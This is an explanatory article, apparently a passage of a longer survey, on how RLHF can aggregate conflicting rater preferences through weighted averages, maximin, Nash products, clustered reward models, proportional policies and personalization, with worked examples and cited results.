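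Under such a policy, no respondent decides the answer alone. If 100 people count equally and one switches from one answer to another, the probability of each of those answers changes by one percentage point, whether the vote was 51–49 or 90–10. But proportional influence doesn't give each user the answer they want. In the two-reply example, a policy that matched the raters' choices would give A 90 per cent of the time, including to the tenth of people who value it at −3. Proportionality is also a poor goal for factual questions, where it would reproduce common mistakes.

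Training a model to match survey answers on one topic usually improved its match on others, especially on trust in institutions after training on politics. But the survey-trained model did worse on most topics in a test of general knowledge. Jo also trained a model on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*. That model improved on the knowledge test, but it often told jokes without punchlines and cut short about a third of its stories.

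Reproducing the split on each question separately can also produce a policy that mixes incompatible views from one answer to the next. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids this by using a set of coherent reward functions, whose split on every pair of answers should match the raters'. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent of the reward functions should score A higher. The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward function, so the raters' disagreement appears as differences between models.

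## Separate reward models and explicit rules for combining them

A developer who trains one reward model on all raters' comparisons gets a rule for combining their preferences without choosing it, usually one close to the Borda count. The developer can instead train a separate reward model for each group of raters and combine the scores by a stated rule. Anyone can then see how the developer traded one group's preferences against another's, and the developer can change the rule without collecting new labels.

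### Three rules, three winners

Suppose raters fall into three groups, with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the total. The table gives invented utilities for three answers, followed by the figure each rule uses to compare them.

| Answer | 60% group | 30% group | 10% group | Weighted average | Lowest utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 1 | **6.4** | 1 | 27 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | 2 | **72** |
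| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | **3** | 60 |

The weighted average counts each group in proportion to its size and picks A. Maximin picks C, the answer whose worst-off group does best. The Nash product multiplies the groups' utilities and picks B, because one very low utility makes the whole product low.

We can find the decisive group by rearranging one group's three utilities among the answers at a time, while the other groups keep theirs. Under the weighted average, only the 60 per cent group can change the winner, and its favourite always wins. Under maximin, the same is true of the 10 per cent group. Under the Nash product, each of the three groups can change the winner, so none decides alone.

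An ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons would also put B first, with a Borda score of 0.65 to A's 0.60.

A developer doesn't have to choose between the average and maximin. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a formula with one setting, α, that covers both:

combined score = (1/α) log( average over raters of e^(α × utility) ).

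As α approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain average. Large negative values approach maximin, and large positive values favour whoever likes the answer most. In the example, A wins when α is zero, B when it is −1 and C when it is −3. Park and colleagues tried five settings but reported only sample outputs. Their reward models scored the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries, and did not represent groups of people.

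### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to the policy as a whole. At each training step, its algorithm calculates the policy's expected reward under each group's reward model and updates the policy to raise the lowest of these, with the usual KL penalty.

A policy that varies its answers can do better for the worst-off group than any single answer can. Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the example gives C 75 per cent of the time and A and B 12.5 per cent each. Every group then averages 4.125, whereas always giving C leaves the 60 per cent group with 3.

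*MPO* (2025) shows that maximin is equivalent to a weighted average that uses the least favourable weights. Here those weights are 34, 19 and 47 per cent, so the group with a tenth of the raters gets nearly half the weight.

Chakraborty and colleagues first used a single reward model, without such a rule, to predict the choices of two groups of simulated raters. When the groups were equal in size, its accuracy was 67 per cent for one and 70 per cent for the other. Accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49 per cent when it was outnumbered two to one and 42 per cent at ten to one, so most of the drop had already occurred at two to one. Accuracy for the larger group stayed at about 72 per cent.

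In a test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced positive, short ones. This was a fairly easy case, because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

A larger test used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters and judging the results. On three pairs of groups, the maximin policy beat the original model 54 to 60 per cent of the time by either group's standard. Policies trained on data split ten to one between the groups won only 45 to 46 per cent of the time by the smaller group's standard. But the maximin policy was trained on an even split, so it is fairer to compare it with ordinary RLHF trained on an even split, which it outperformed by between less than 1 and 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, each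 win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

*APPA* (2026) proposes a gentler version. Every group keeps a positive weight at every step. Groups whose rewards have lagged get more weight, which falls as they catch up.

### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Developers often know which comparisons came from the same rater but not which group that rater belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues handle this with a form of expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing the groups and fitting the models:

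1. Start with as many reward models as there are supposed groups.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
3. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the assignments settle.

After the fourth round, all of their simulated raters were in the correct group. Real raters are harder to sort, especially if they have made few comparisons, and only comparisons on which the groups disagree help. Suppose two groups favour opposite answers on such comparisons, and each rater chooses their group's answer 80 per cent of the time. Sorting raters by one of these comparisons each would put 20 per cent in the wrong group, while using ten would put about 2 per cent there.

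Someone must also choose the number of groups. Park and colleagues prove a bound showing that more groups leave fewer comparisons for each reward model, which makes its estimates noisier, while fewer groups force people with different preferences to share a model. They tested two clusters on the five most prolific raters in OpenAI's summary dataset, with 5,373 comparisons from each. For models built on Llama 3 8B, the clustered reward models predicted these raters' choices significantly better than a single pooled one. This shows that raters differ, but a sample of five people is too small to show that a population falls into two groups.

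Nobody can recover the groups from comparisons that lack rater identifiers. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Raters then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly if half ranked the answers B, A, C and half C, A, B, so the two populations produce the same comparison data, even though nobody in the first puts B first and half of the second does.

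*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* therefore matches only the vote shares, without trying to find the true groups. Its training method adds one reward model at a time, fitting each to the part of the vote shares that the earlier ones do not account for. On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than could any single model that assigns the whole vote to one side of each comparison. This is a weak baseline, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can express a 60–40 split through the gap between its scores.

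Clustering errors do the most harm to small groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters belong to a majority and 100 to a minority, and the algorithm puts 10 per cent of each in the wrong cluster. The majority's cluster is still almost pure, but the minority's now holds 90 of its own members and 90 outsiders. If the groups always disagree, the minority's reward model learns from an even split and scores both answers the same. Maximin would then rely on a reward model that represents neither group's preferences.

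Separate reward models can help even when raters are clustered imperfectly. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Clustering by the text of the preferred answers recovered the groups only partly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate reward models still raised accuracy from the pooled model's 46.9 per cent to 67.9 per cent and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The pooled model was less accurate than a coin toss, so the gain might have been smaller against a better baseline. Because the groups were equal in size, the experiment also didn't test what happens to an outnumbered group.

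### Groups in proportion to their size

Another possible rule chooses each group's favourite in proportion to the group's share of raters. In the three-group example, the policy would give A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. Voting theorists call this a random dictatorship because it is equivalent to picking one rater at random and following that person's first choice.

Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the exact shares, but they do set an upper limit on each one, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. If only 40 per cent of raters prefer B to A, at most 40 per cent can have B as their favourite. The limit for each answer is its lowest vote share against any rival. Here the limits are 60 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C. Kim and colleagues make the policy's probabilities proportional to these limits, which gives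 55, 36 and 9 per cent. These probabilities are close to the true shares, and calculating them requires no clusters or identifiers.

The estimate gets worse when there are many answers. With M answers, no method based on pairwise vote shares can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of the probability that its number of supporters would justify, which is a tenth when there are 20 answers.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, the worst-represented film got 49 per cent of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some films nothing. But the proportional policy's recommendations were less popular, beating randomly chosen films 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF. A developer can adjust the method to move between these results, but can't fully achieve both proportionality and popularity, because a rule that always picks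 the majority's winner gives no share to the films other people prefer.

The researchers also trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on simulated preferences. When raters disagreed about style, the worst-represented group got 50 per cent of its share, compared with 38 per cent under direct preference optimisation. When they disagreed about the level of expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent. These measurements were noisy because GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited.

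### How much average utility training can lose

A developer who cares only about the average still needs to know how far ordinary training falls short of it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the trained policy,

and look for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 4 means that users could end up with a quarter of the value they might have had.

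In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to a user, who chooses X over Y with probability σ(s × (value of X − value of Y)). The larger s is, the more reliably users choose the answer they value more. At s = 10, they choose it 73 per cent of the time when the values differ by 0.1. The table gives approximate bounds for large s and unlimited data.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
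|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between s and s²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose answers raters would prefer, on average, at least half the time to those of any other policy allowed by the KL limit. It is unrelated to the Nash product despite the name. At s = 10, it guarantees about a fifth of the best achievable average. No method can guarantee more if each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers.

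The KL limit hurts RLHF because it can rule out the answers that the reward model learned most about. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a construction. At s = 10, almost everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but 3 raters in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which appears about 22,000 times as often as A or B.

C beats both of the others almost every time. B wins rarely, and mainly among its devoted supporters, but it still wins slightly more often than A and so gets a higher score. This would do no harm if the policy could choose C. But suppose the reference model almost never writes C, and the KL limit keeps the policy from learning to. Three raters in 10,000 then make the policy choose B over A, against everyone else's preference, and the average utility is 0.0003 instead of 0.1.

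The usual KL penalty produces the same policies as a suitably chosen KL limit, so replacing one with the other doesn't remove the problem. But the example needs an extreme mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

Low distortion doesn't protect minorities either. In the three-group example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so Nash learning without a KL limit would always choose A. Maximising the average itself would require many comparisons from each rater, which is a good reason to keep rater identifiers even if the developer has no interest in maximin.

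### Objections to the rules

Maximin ignores group size. If the 10 per cent group shrank to one rater in 10,000, the rule would still pick C over A, even though that rater would gain only 4 points and each member of the largest group would lose 6. A low quantile, by contrast, lets a group veto an answer only if the group reaches a minimum size. Maximin may be right when the worst-off group faces serious harm, but it gives the same protection to an unusual formatting preference.

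The rules also depend on a point of utility meaning the same thing in every group, which can't be determined from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 2 to all of a group's utilities changes none of its choices. Yet doing this for the 10 per cent group changes the maximin winner from C to B, and doing it for the 60 per cent group changes the Nash winner from B to C. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted sums of the groups' utilities are the only rules that avoid this problem while scoring each answer from its own utilities alone.

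Nash bargaining avoids the problem by subtracting each group's lowest utility before multiplying. In the example it picks B, because B is the only answer that no group ranks last. But the result depends on which bad answers are on the list.

Weighted averages have a comparability problem of their own, because a group that wavers out of tiredness still appears to have weak preferences.

Whoever defines the groups can also change the winner. If the developer merged the 30 and 10 per cent groups and averaged their utilities, maximin would pick B instead of C. If the developer recorded the 60 per cent group as four identical groups, the Nash product would pick A instead of B. Weighting the Nash product by group size stops such a split from changing the winner, but no formula can determine whether two sets of people belong in the same group. Shirali and colleagues favour the average as the default,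 but call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Personalization and its limits

Much of this conflict disappears if different people can get different answers. If each group in the example got its favourite, average utility would be 7.7, compared with 6.4 for the best shared answer, and no group would fall below 5.

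Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and prediction tasks. Cost is now less of an obstacle, because a developer can store each user's preferences in a small add-on to a shared model, and one system runs thousands of these add-ons on a single graphics processor.

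Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning some people gain and nobody loses. That is plausible for tone or length, if the system knows what the user wants. But the system has no history for a new user, and a wrong guess can be worse for that user than a compromise. For example, a member of the 10 per cent group who got the 60 per cent group's favourite would receive 1 point, compared with 2 from the compromise, B.

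Personalization also carries risks that pooling doesn't. A personalized system has to collect intimate data, and knowing a person's beliefs and weaknesses lets it manipulate them more effectively. If it always caters to current tastes, it may also keep people from changing their minds. Gârbacea considers these risks manageable if users can inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. But pooling also affects opinion. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

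Some outputs have to be the same for everyone. A platform must either remove a public comment or leave it up, even if readers disagree. Shirali and colleagues add cases where the system can't tell which type of user it is serving, and cases where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to third parties the same for all users. Gârbacea would also allow free personalization of style and require safeguards for value-laden topics.

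People also disagree about where those boundaries lie, such as whether a blunt joke about religion is a matter of style or a harm to others. One user's settings can't resolve that question for the people the joke is about. Gârbacea proposes setting the limits through transparent deliberation that people can challenge, but doesn't specify who would take part or how their votes would count.
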